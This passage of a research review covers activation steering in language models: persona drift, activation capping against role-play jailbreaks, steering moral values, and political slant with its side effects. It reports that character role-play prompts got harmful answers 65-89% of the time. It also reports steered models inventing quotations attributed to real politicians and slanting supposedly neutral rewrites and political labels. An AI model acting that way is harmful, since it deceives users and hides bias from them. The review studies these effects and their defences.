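The researchers next followed models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. The further a model was from the Assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance was only part of the reason, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon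 gave more harmful answers.

To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0), with v of length 1.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 1.5. An activation of (2, 1) has a component of 2.0 along v, which is above τ, so the formula leaves it unchanged. An activation of (0.5, 0.25) has a component of 0.5, which is 1.0 too low. The formula adds 1.0 × v and gives (1.1, 1.05), whose component is 1.5. Ordinary steering would have changed both activations.

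Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested prompts that ask a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still work. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results might be slightly worse on new ones.

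Capping is a promising safeguard because it leaves most activations unchanged. But it probably makes harmless role-play harder, since a ghost in a children's story is as far from the Assistant as many villains are. It can also only be as good as the default character, which the developer chooses.

### Steering moral values

Most experiments on steering values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of about 20 basic values that people everywhere hold to different degrees. The theory arranges them in a circle. Benevolence (care for people close to you) is near universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), because people who hold one tend to hold the other. Self-direction is opposite conformity, because acting on one often means giving up the other.

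Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors form the same circle. They made vectors for 20 values from about 26,000 examples, each pairing an answer that expresses a value with a neutral one. If the values are spaced evenly around the circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the expected similarity of any two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers compared the expected and actual similarities for all 190 pairs.

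In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the rank correlation was 0.51 for vectors built from sparse autoencoder features and 0.46 for ordinary contrastive activation addition. In the version trained to follow instructions, these fell to 0.33 and 0.24. The match is therefore loose, and looser in the kind of model people use. The study's very small p-values overstate the certainty of these correlations, because they treat the 190 pairs as independent although each vector appears in 19 of them.

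Other methods search directly for a vector that produces the desired answers. These vectors steered about as well, but their correlations with the circle were at most 0.12. A vector can evidently make a model express a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. Vectors that matched the circle better had more human-like side effects, raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones. Steering a model towards achievement with such a vector would probably make it favour power as well.

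Moral foundations theory divides morality differently, into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Abootorabi and colleagues found the same contrast between the two groups of methods when they used these foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to study the foundations' causal role by deriving a vector for each one from short moral scenarios, checking the vectors against human-labelled Reddit posts, and steering with them to measure changes in moral behaviour. Such steering might have political effects. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that in people, the balance between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups together predicts political orientation.

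Steering a model precisely towards one ethical theory is harder, because the theories overlap so much inside the models that Cintas and colleagues studied. Bigelow and colleagues steered models towards moral nihilism, but they mostly measured yes-or-no answers. It is much easier for a model to agree that nothing is really wrong than to reason consistently as a nihilist about a difficult case.

### Fitting answers to individual users

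People who ask for advice often have to trade one value against another, and a model that gives everyone the same advice will suit some of them badly. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) selected 152 very different profiles from a survey of 959 Americans who completed a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. They expressed scores relative to each person's average, so a negative score means that the person cares less about that value than about most other values.

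Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method first has a language model rate how relevant each value is to a question, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value. Suppose a user scores 1.2 on security, 0.4 on achievement and −0.9 on stimulation, and asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. If the model rates security and stimulation 1 and achievement 0.5, the products are 1.2 for security, −0.9 for stimulation and 0.2 for achievement. The method selects the two values with the highest products, security and achievement, and the prompt also tells the model to give stimulation less weight. They used only two values because adding more vectors weakened each one and risked making the text incoherent.

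The study compared the resulting answers across 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. Prompts that named only the relevant values matched users' profiles better than prompts that gave the whole profile or the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Adding steering or light retraining to the short prompt improved the match further, and adding retraining worked best overall. So steering seems useful here as a supplement to a good prompt. The study measured whether answers expressed a user's values, not whether the user would find the advice helpful. A close match could also mean that the model tells people what they already think, including about politics.

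Self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, were the hardest to steer. PERSONA reports a similar resistance to self-interest, and training a model to be a considerate assistant could explain both. But the resistance isn't universal, since Bhandari and colleagues reduced Llama 3's agreeableness from 4.2 to 1.3 out of 5.

In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Diaconescu (2026) used real preferences instead of a questionnaire. They came from the PRISM dataset, which records the model responses that people from varied backgrounds preferred. Diaconescu made a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and applied it in layers 16 to 22. The aim was to bring the toxicity of the model's answers, as rated by an automatic tool, closer to that of the preferred responses, which is a narrower goal than matching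 a person's values.

With one vector for everyone, the average error on 100 prompts fell by 31% at a strength of 0.3 and by 24% at 0.6, though only the second result was statistically significant. The initial error was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the larger improvement was less than 0.01. People also did not always want lower toxicity. After a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal, steering made the model hedge, but the user had preferred a response that engaged with the argument.

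For individual users, Diaconescu combined four vectors (toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats), weighted by what each person had disliked, and tested whether steering raised the probability of the user's preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The personal vectors did so in 59.9% of 197 cases, compared with 54.3% for the shared vector and 50% by chance. With a standard error of about 3.6 points, the personal vectors are probably better than chance, but their lead over the shared vector could be due to chance. The 59.9% is also the best result from several steering strengths, so it is somewhat inflated.

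Stronger steering soon ruined the text. Diaconescu measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. Perplexity was 7.7 without steering, but the shared vector raised it to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and to 48,581 at 2.0, where the model repeated itself in loops. The personal vectors reduced the toxicity error by 15% to 20% and kept the text fluent. But only the shared vector's result at a strength of 0.6 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of settings tried.

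## Steering political answers left, right or toward neutrality

Steering can make a model's political writing more liberal or more conservative without any change to the prompt. The effect is clear when averaged over many essays, but single answers are much less predictable, and some move opposite to the intended direction. Removing a slant has proved harder than adding one, partly because researchers have struggled to measure whether the slant is gone.

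### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They had Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna write essays on nine issues: immigration, abortion, guns, climate change, free speech, the regulation of social media, trust in science, LGBTQ rights and same-sex marriage. They started each reply with the issue and the words "I believe that", which made it hard for the model to avoid taking a position. They steered the models along the directions their probes had found, in 16 to 96 attention heads, at seven strengths from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). They generated one essay for each combination of model, issue, number of heads and strength, for a total of 1,134.

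GPT-4o rated the ideology of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. To check these ratings, ten Americans (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of the essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their averages, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores than the other. But the sample was small and Llama 2 wrote all 21 essays, so nobody checked the ratings of the other two models' essays. Averaging could also hide disagreements between Democrats and Republicans about what counts as moderate.

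When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between strength and conservative slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering fewer heads had less effect. (GPT-4o's instructions made 7 the most liberal score, while the results treat scores below 4 as liberal. The researchers presumably reversed the scores, and their sample essays leave little doubt about the direction of the effect.)

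These correlations are moderate. Steering strength accounts for about 37% of the variation in ratings in Llama 2 and about 15% in the other two models. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from differences between issues. Suppose each increase of 10 in α moved every essay exactly 0.3 points to the right, but essays on climate change always started two points to the left of essays on immigration. The correlation would be perfect within each issue but only about 0.51 for the two together. The overall figures may understate how consistently steering moves essays on a single issue.

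Steering had the expected effect on all nine issues. It worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and had a smaller effect on topics like free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion, which would give the model more positions to draw on. On gun control and climate change, the models also wrote much longer essays when steered left than when steered right.

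Without steering, all three models wrote essays that GPT-4o rated as somewhat liberal. Llama 2's unsteered statement on immigration supported both a path to citizenship and border security. With steering at a strength of −20, the model wrote about "systemic injustices and inequalities". At 20, it wrote in favor of immigration "based on merit" and against "socialism or globalism".

Its statement on same-sex marriage, at the same strength of 20, contradicts itself. It first supports everyone's right to marry whomever they choose, whatever their sexual orientation, and then defines marriage as between a man and a woman. Steering seems to have left the model's default position in the opening sentence and changed the rest. A rater could reasonably call this statement conservative, so an operator can't use a rating of slant to judge whether the argument makes sense.

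Kim and colleagues also tested steering on two events from after September 2022, when Llama 2's training data ended, and supplied the facts as neutral bullet points. One was the 2023 strike by American car workers. Llama 2 praised the workers' solidarity when steered left and wrote a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary when steered right. The other was the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to promote nuclear energy, which the model supported at every steering strength shown. Steering changed only its reasons, from help for "marginalized communities" on the left to independence from Russia and China on the right. Though there were only two events, the results suggest that steering does more than retrieve memorised opinions. They also suggest that steering can slant a model's reasons without changing its position, which a reader checking only the position would miss.

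### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam looked more closely at how the text changes. The prompts were 150 unfinished sentences on subjects such as health care, taxes and affirmative action, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam steered it at layer 18, either by ablating the partisan direction or by pushing activations along it by 15% to 30% of their length. One prompt was about Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance covering every American. These completions come from the weakest push, 15%, and from ablation:

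| Intervention | Completion of "Medicare for All would" |
|---|---|
| Ablation | "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy" |
| Push to the left | "mean every American has comprehensive health insurance coverage", a "more equitable and effective" system |
| Push to the right | "be a nightmare for taxpayers", in the words of a Republican congressman who predicts a huge tax increase |

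Steering the model in the two directions produced opposite positions. The results were similar for a $15 minimum wage. The model cited the Economic Policy Institute on the millions of workers whose pay would rise when it was steered left, and the libertarian Cato Institute on the cost to an average family when it was steered right.

For other prompts, steering changed the vocabulary and style of argument more than the content. For "Bernie Sanders represents", steering left produced "a champion of the working class" and steering right produced "the radical left". Tam also puts "Repealing Obamacare would" in this group, because the model's completions opposed repeal in both directions, quoting a Democratic senator when steered left and listing medical charities when steered right. But steering right should produce arguments for repeal, so this example is at least as much a failure of steering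 as a change of style.

Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on answers about expanding the Supreme Court, an idea supported mainly by Democrats. When steered left, the model called expansion a "grave threat" to democracy, and when steered right, it argued that Congress could lawfully raise the number of judges to 13. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and the reverse.

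Tam considers the third pattern, invented attributions, the most serious. The model attributed the quotation about a nightmare for taxpayers to Mo Brooks, a congressman at the time, and included a specific figure of 20–30% for the tax increase. It attributed the "grave threat" remark to Barack Obama and specified the type of fundraising event where he supposedly made it. Tam could not trace either statement to the person named. In other completions, the model attributed invented statements to doctors and public health officials, including Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky when steered left and Marc Siegel and Paul Offit when steered right.

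Tam argues that these inventions differ from ordinary errors because the model picks speakers who fit the direction of the steering. The speaker's party often fits, but the opinion fits less often. Obama is a Democrat, but the model attributed to him a remark against a mainly Democratic idea. Offit, best known for defending vaccines, isn't an obvious authority for the American right.

It is also unclear how much steering contributes to these inventions. Ablation, which should make the text less partisan, produced an invented newspaper byline with a date and time. Many of the completions look like web pages, with headlines, bylines and blurbs for podcasts. A model continuing a news article will often add a quotation even without steering. Perhaps the format of the prompt makes a quotation likely, and steering influences who it is attributed to. Comparing the number of invented quotations with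 and without steering would test this.

Tam's examples show that reversed positions, changes of register and invented quotations occur. Tam does not count how many of the 150 prompts led to them, so an operator could not use the examples to estimate their frequency. No independent rater judged the completions, and the examples include no unsteered completion for comparison.

The size of the pushes is also uncertain, because Tam describes their strength in two conflicting ways. If it was a fraction of the component along the partisan direction, a 15% push on similar unfinished sentences would cover less than a sixth of the gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. That seems too small to reverse a position on health care, and much of the variation between completions would then be due to chance. A push of 15% of the full length would probably be many times larger, which fits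 the dramatic examples better.

### Prompts with no political content

Tam also steered the model's answers to five questions that do not mention politics. When asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left. If steered right, it recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and emphasised low costs. Its answer about the American Dream described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on the mistreatment of Black Americans when steered left, and an episode of the conservative *Federalist Radio Hour* when steered right. Its advice on home energy hardly changed.

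Tam also counts advice on cars as unaffected, and concludes that the partisan direction matters only for culturally loaded subjects. This is plausible. If liberals and conservatives write differently about cities but similarly about boilers, a model trained on their writing would learn a partisan difference for cities but not for boilers.

But the answers about cars differed. The model suggested a Honda CR-V when steered left, and when steered right it gave a list that included a Tesla and a Toyota Prius, which are not stereotypically conservative cars. The difference looks like chance or a side effect with no political meaning. If so, some of the difference between the two lists of cities could also be chance. The fifth question, about the biggest challenge facing young people, gives another reason for caution, because the model steered right talked about affordable housing and a living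 wage, which are usually associated with the left.

The cities do fit the direction of the steering well, and the result deserves a larger test. A researcher could generate a hundred answers in each condition and count how often each city appears. If the pattern held up, it would mean people could receive politically slanted advice on questions where they have no reason to look for it.

### Anthropic's features and what came after

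Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested political steering in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The researchers chose 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology from the millions they had found. They steered with each feature and had the model answer each multiple-choice question ten times. Some questions, about abortion and immigration, came from the model-written collection that Cintas and colleagues also used.

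The researchers first looked for steering strengths that did not damage the model. For all 29 features, accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 on their scale and fell sharply outside that range. Within it, raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. These seem to be percentage points, because the report describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

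Across the same range, the anti-abortion feature unexpectedly raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed it by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active when the model processed text about immigration. A feature for awareness of gender bias also unexpectedly increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

Anthropic's researchers labelled each feature by the texts that activated it, but concluded that those texts are a poor guide to the effect of increasing its activation. For example, increasing a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias might make a model avoid stereotypes, or might just make it focus more on gender. They also concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

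Anthropic's political results all came from multiple-choice questions, which its researchers listed as a limitation. Kim and colleagues later used essays to show that political steering also works on open-ended writing, at least in small models, and with directions from probes instead of features.

Hu and colleagues' probes suggest that models have something like a general political axis, which may help explain the link between abortion and immigration. A feature for anti-abortion views may lie partly along that axis. The immigration feature may mostly represent the topic, so that raising it makes a model focus on immigration without favouring either side.

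More specific directions might reduce the spillover. Hu and colleagues report that their vectors can steer answers towards targeted political leanings. The next test would be to use these vectors to steer on one issue and measure the change on the others, as Anthropic did.

Tam's feature experiments support Anthropic's warning about labels, because a feature that reliably responded to partisan tweets could still be useless for producing partisan text. Steering with individual partisan features changed the text of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but not that of the assistant version. Tam concludes that training the assistant disconnected the model's partisan representations from its output. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Tam's earlier results, in which pushing the same assistant along the whole partisan direction did change its output. A single feature may be too small a part of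 that direction to have a visible effect.

In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic's researchers found that prompts had similar effects to steering, including spillover between issues. The spillover may therefore reflect how models organise political views more than any flaw in steering.

### Reducing a slant

A developer might instead want to use steering to make a model more balanced. In Anthropic's study, raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype. Measured age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Raising a feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced bias in all nine categories, but also slightly reduced accuracy on the same test.

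When the researchers turned up a feature for political neutrality, the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%. They describe 50% as neutral, but a confused model picking at random would also score 50%, and Bigelow and colleagues saw answers drift towards 50% when they steered too hard. Confusion is probably not the main explanation here, since the model did nearly as well as usual on general knowledge. Still, the score doesn't show whether the model sees both sides or gives one-sided answers, half of them in each direction.

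Tam points out that questionnaires that ask a model to agree or disagree rule out the most balanced response, which is to explain that there are arguments on both sides. Studies that use these questionnaires usually find that models lean left, but the assistant version of Llama 3.1 gave balanced answers when Tam prompted it with unfinished sentences. A method that moves a model's questionnaire score to the centre may therefore have little effect on its ordinary writing.

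#### Keyword scores

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (*Steering Towards Fairness*, 2025) tried to reduce political slant in a Mistral and a DeepSeek model, each with about 7 billion parameters. They turned the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale and a social one, into pairs of opposing prompts in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They then trained a linear probe at each of five layers to separate the two sides. One method steered a single layer with that layer's own vector. The other, an ensemble, averaged the five vectors, giving more weight to those that separated the sides better, and added the result at all five layers.

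The ensemble reduced social bias by 50% to 60% but economic bias by less than 5%. The single-layer method reduced economic bias by up to 30% but barely changed social bias. Nadeem and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but they don't have a convincing explanation for why each works mainly on one kind of bias.

The measure of bias is a serious weakness. It relies largely on counting words from short lists. On the social scale, "equality", "rights" and "justice" count as progressive, and "traditional", "moral" and "heritage" as conservative. The score is

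bias = (p − c) / (p + c),

where p and c are the numbers of progressive and conservative words. (The published formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer containing the word "rights" once and no other listed word scores 1, the maximum, even if it argues that immigrants should have fewer rights. One that uses "rights" and "traditional" once each scores 0. An answer with none of the listed words also scores 0, however partisan it is. Steering could therefore halve the measured bias by making the model vaguer or changing its vocabulary.

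For Urdu, the researchers used a separate program that estimates how strongly an answer agrees with a statement, on a scale from −10 to 10:

| Model | Economic, before | Economic, after | Social, before | Social, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

All four scores ended closer to zero, but the two models started on opposite sides of it. Political steering would therefore have to move them in opposite directions. The method as described, however, steers both models towards the same political end, at a fixed strength of 1.0. The researchers may have reversed the vectors for one model. Otherwise, the steered answers may have been less definite, which could move the scores towards zero without any change in political outlook.

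The starting scores were also small for a scale that runs to 10. The check on writing quality covered only length, vocabulary variety and whether the text contained a grammatical sentence, so a bland or irrelevant answer could pass. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keyword lists can miss subtle bias and that human evaluation is needed. They also warn that steering towards the centre could suppress legitimate or minority views.

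#### Steering in many languages

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, extended this work to 33 languages and versions of the test for 50 countries. They too found that a model's positions varied with the language, so a vector from English might point in the wrong direction in Urdu. Their method rotates each language's activations to line up with those for English, then uses one shared vector for all the languages.

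It also varies the strength from word to word, using the formula

strength = maximum × (1 − u),

where u is 0 if the model is certain of the next word and 1 if all the candidates are equally likely. With two candidates at 90% and 10%, u is about 0.47, so the method applies a little over half of the maximum push. At 50% each it applies none. The idea is to correct confident, one-sided statements and leave balanced ones alone.

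However, a model's certainty about a word is a poor sign of political bias. A model can be almost certain that "States" follows "United" and much less certain whether to call a policy "reform" or "amnesty". The formula would then push hardest where it makes no political difference. A method that learns which tokens matter, like Heyman and Vandeputte's, might do better.

Nadeem and colleagues report a moderate reduction in slant for Mistral and a larger one for DeepSeek, with little loss of fluency. Their approach addresses the risk that a correction that works only in English could leave people using other languages with a more slanted model. But aligning every language with English may also carry over English-language assumptions about where the political centre is.

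#### Removing the partisan direction

Tam's ablations of the partisan direction were a more direct attempt at neutrality. After ablation, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of a senator from Vermont. The completion on the minimum wage included both benefits for workers and possible job losses. But the one on Medicare for All sounded conservative, and the one on Obamacare included a warning of a public health crisis if Congress repealed it.

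These remnants are hard to classify. Tam describes the ablated answer on expanding the Supreme Court as left-leaning, but the example shown calls expansion "a disaster for American democracy", a view more common among Republicans. Several raters from different parties would classify the answers more reliably than one reader.

Tam offers three possible reasons for the remaining slant. The slant could be spread through the model's weights instead of lying along one direction. The model may represent partisanship in several directions, of which the probe found only the strongest. Or later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from other information after it is removed at layer 18.

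Another possibility is that removing the component doesn't produce a neutral activation. In *The Neutral Mask*, the assistant version's activations were well to the Republican side of zero even though its answers were balanced. Setting the component to zero would move a typical activation towards the Democratic side of the probe by about as much as the gap between the two parties' tweets. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' probes gave slightly conservative average readings on unsteered essays for all three models, although GPT-4o rated the unsteered statements in their steering experiment as liberal. It might work better to set the component to its average value for answers that people from both parties consider balanced. The position of zero would not explain the conservative answer on Medicare for All, though, so it is unlikely to be the whole problem.

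Ordinary training seems to have removed slant more consistently than ablation did. Tam gave the same unfinished sentences to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union, a liberal-leaning legal group, as "we". It described abortion access as a right but Medicare for All as a disaster. The assistant version described the organisations from the outside and listed arguments on each side of the policies. Its scores on the partisan direction also covered less than a quarter of the base version's range. Steering therefore looks like a second choice for producing balanced answers if a developer can retrain the model. It may be more useful to people who cannot afford retraining, or who want to correct a particular slant that remains after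 training.

### Judging, rewriting and voting

A direction that changes what a model writes about immigration might also change how it judges people's writing or predicts how they will vote. Zhang tested this in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using Kim and colleagues' steering method. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 statements in the style of 40 members of Congress, on abortion, a border wall, access to bathrooms for transgender people, and aid to Ukraine, Israel and Gaza. The steered models then classified each statement as leaning liberal or conservative.

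When steered far to the left, Llama 2 labeled most of the statements conservative, and when steered far to the right, it labeled the great majority liberal. Zhang compares this to human confirmation bias. It also resembles how committed partisans see moderates as belonging to the other side.

The other models were less consistent. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label, for different numbers of steered heads. A negative number means that the model behaved like Llama 2. A positive one means that steering it to the left made it call more statements liberal. (Zhang's description of the scoring implies the opposite signs, but the results for Llama 2 make the intended meaning clear.)

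| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only seven averages, one for each steering strength. A correlation near 1 or −1 means that the labels changed steadily, but the change could be small. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 represents its own ideology and the ideology of a text along the same direction. A simpler explanation is that steering to the left makes the word "liberal" more likely. Neither explanation accounts for the reversal at 32 heads. An operator could not assume that a vector would have the same effect on another model, or even on the same model with a different number of heads.

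Steering's effect on a model's judgment matters because companies and researchers use language models to moderate posts and label political texts. A steered model could apply a different standard to each party even if it never wrote political text itself.

Zhang also asked Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 rated the results. The rewrites shifted in whichever direction Zhang steered the model. One statement asked schools to respect students' privacy while making everyone feel safe. Without steering, the model produced a balanced version. When steered left, it added a reference to "systemic oppression and discrimination", and when steered right, it put more emphasis on individuals and then became incoherent. Steering can therefore override an explicit request for neutrality, and the model would still present the text to the user as neutral.

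Zhang proposed that gentle steering might help a model detect and remove bias. The rewriting experiment did not test this, because it used only strengths of −30, 0 and 30. It also did not test whether weaker steering could slant a rewrite without making it incoherent enough to alert a user.

Voting was much harder to steer. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether that person would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden at every steering strength in all three models. For the conservative persona, steering Llama 3.1 to the right made a vote for Trump more likely, but steering Llama 2 to the right made a vote for Biden more likely. Qwen's answers changed very little.

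One of Zhang's explanations is that the choice of candidate depends not only on ideology but also on other factors, such as what the model knows about the candidates and how different groups vote. Another is that training the models to be agreeable has given them a preference for Biden. In a later master's thesis, Zhang adds that the instruction to answer as a liberal may already have pushed the model so far that steering could add little.

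This last explanation fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that the effects of prompts and steering add up in log odds. If the instruction gives Biden log odds of 6, the model chooses him 99.8% of the time. Steering to the right that subtracts 2 would reduce this only to 98.2%, too small a change to notice in 40 prompts. The same steering would lower an even chance to 12%. Liberals did mostly favour Biden, so the model was also answering correctly, and its stability need not mean that it resisted steering. Leaving out the persona, or describing an undecided voter, would allow steering to change the answers more.

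These results matter for social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. If they steer a model to the right to imitate conservative voters, they could get more conservative essays but also, at least with Llama 2, more votes for Biden.

In the same thesis, Zhang also used directions derived from text to steer the images produced by Janus-Pro, a model that generates both text and pictures. For the prompt "A politician", steering to the left gave the politician a softer expression, and steering to the right gave a stiffer posture and a more severe face. Much stronger steering to the left put Hillary Clinton in a high-collared Chinese-style suit, surrounded by a crowd, while much stronger steering to the right put her in a black leather jacket. Like Tam's completions, these are individual examples, and the changes look more like caricatures of political extremes than like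 ordinary liberal or conservative politicians.

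## Side effects and unreliable control

Steering a model's views on one issue can change its answers on others. The same vector may do nothing for some prompts, or push the answer the wrong way. Overlap between directions explains many side effects. The failures have several causes, and researchers can now predict some of these failures.

### Why moving one trait moves others

Let v be a steering vector and g the direction for some other property, both of length 1. Pushing an activation h by α units along v changes its component along g as follows:

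(h + αv) · g = h · g + α cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and g. The side effect is the push multiplied by the cosine.

Suppose the direction for opposing gun control is (1, 0) and the direction for opposing taxes is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. A push of 5 units against gun control then also moves the activation 3 units against taxes. An operator can prevent this by removing the shared part from the gun-control vector, which researchers call orthogonalising. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling to length 1. A push along this new vector has no effect on the tax component. But 5 units now move the activation only 4 units against gun control, so the operator needs 6.25 units to get the original effect. With a cosine of 0.9, the operator would need about 11.5 units, and strong pushes tend to make text incoherent.

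This arithmetic is exact only at the layer where the push happens. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether a model's answers follow it. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly", then asked Llama models which of two opposites they associated with each of 360 words. While a model was deciding whether "piano" was more soft or hard, for example, they pushed the activations for "piano" towards "beautiful". They left the other tokens alone, so the push could not insert "soft" directly into the answer. The closer two directions were, the more a push along one changed the answers about the other.

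The overlaps also resembled human associations, with the cosines between directions closely tracking the correlations between 1,750 Americans' ratings of the same words. Three components explained more than 45% of the variation among the directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about 9% if all 32 directions had been at right angles to each other. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that earlier work generally treated such side effects as random. If the side effects depend on the cosine, an operator can predict many of them before steering the model.

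Side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer, not that its concepts are more independent. Steering it strongly enough to get the intended effects would presumably bring the side effects back.

Steering a model's personality can have fairly modest side effects. Feng and colleagues found that steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness. Political views may overlap more than personality traits do, which could be why steering with Anthropic's anti-abortion feature also shifted answers about immigration.

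A steering vector may get some of its effect from neighbouring features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to push sparse autoencoder features to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less force, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute this to the push also moving the neighbours, some of which encourage refusal too. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may be among the least precise, but this is a guess because the study did not measure side effects.

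Orthogonalising helps only if the data contain examples of one trait without the other. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) applied it to warmth and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). This made the results clearer but did not eliminate the interference. The designers of the training examples had meant each one to show a single trait, but hardly any turned out to be warm without being sycophantic. Political texts probably have the same problem. Few American writers want both a ban on abortion and open borders, so a researcher trying to separate those issues would have little natural text to learn from.

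### A persona changes how concepts relate

The angles between directions also depend on the prompt. A one-sentence political persona was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B associate that side's words with "good" ones. To see how far this reorganisation went, Kozlowski and colleagues built 33 directions separately under each persona, three quarters of the way through the model. These are the cosines between the "liberal" end of the political direction and the positive end of five others:

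| Concept | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us (not them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Successful | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Wise | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| Strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |

Without a persona, all five were between −0.03 and 0.10. Concepts that are less obviously political also shifted. Under the liberal persona, "collective" was close to "good" and "strong", but under the conservative one it was almost unrelated to either. The conservative persona also brought "hard", as opposed to "soft", closer to "good" and "certain".

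Other models changed in much the same way. Kozlowski and colleagues tested eight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and calculated how much each of the 528 cosines differed between the two personas. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The researchers also trained simple word-vector models on partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens for each side. The differences between the liberal and conservative word-vector models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences in the language models. The personas therefore seem to reproduce real partisan associations, but they might exaggerate them, since doubling every difference would not change the correlation.

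Adding one fixed vector to every activation could not produce this change at the layer where the vector is added. Each direction is the average activation for one set of words minus the average for another, so the added vector cancels out. This fits the researchers' view that a persona is more than a direction added to an otherwise fixed space. A steering vector might still reorganise concepts in later layers, but the researchers did not test that.

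They did test whether the reorganisation changes the side effects of steering. If "feminine" is near "good" under one persona and near "bad" under the other, a push towards "feminine" should improve the model's rating of a word in the first case and worsen it in the second. They steered along each direction while the model rated 1,000 words on the others, which gave 1,056 combinations. The table shows how well three sets of cosines predicted the side effects, as correlations:

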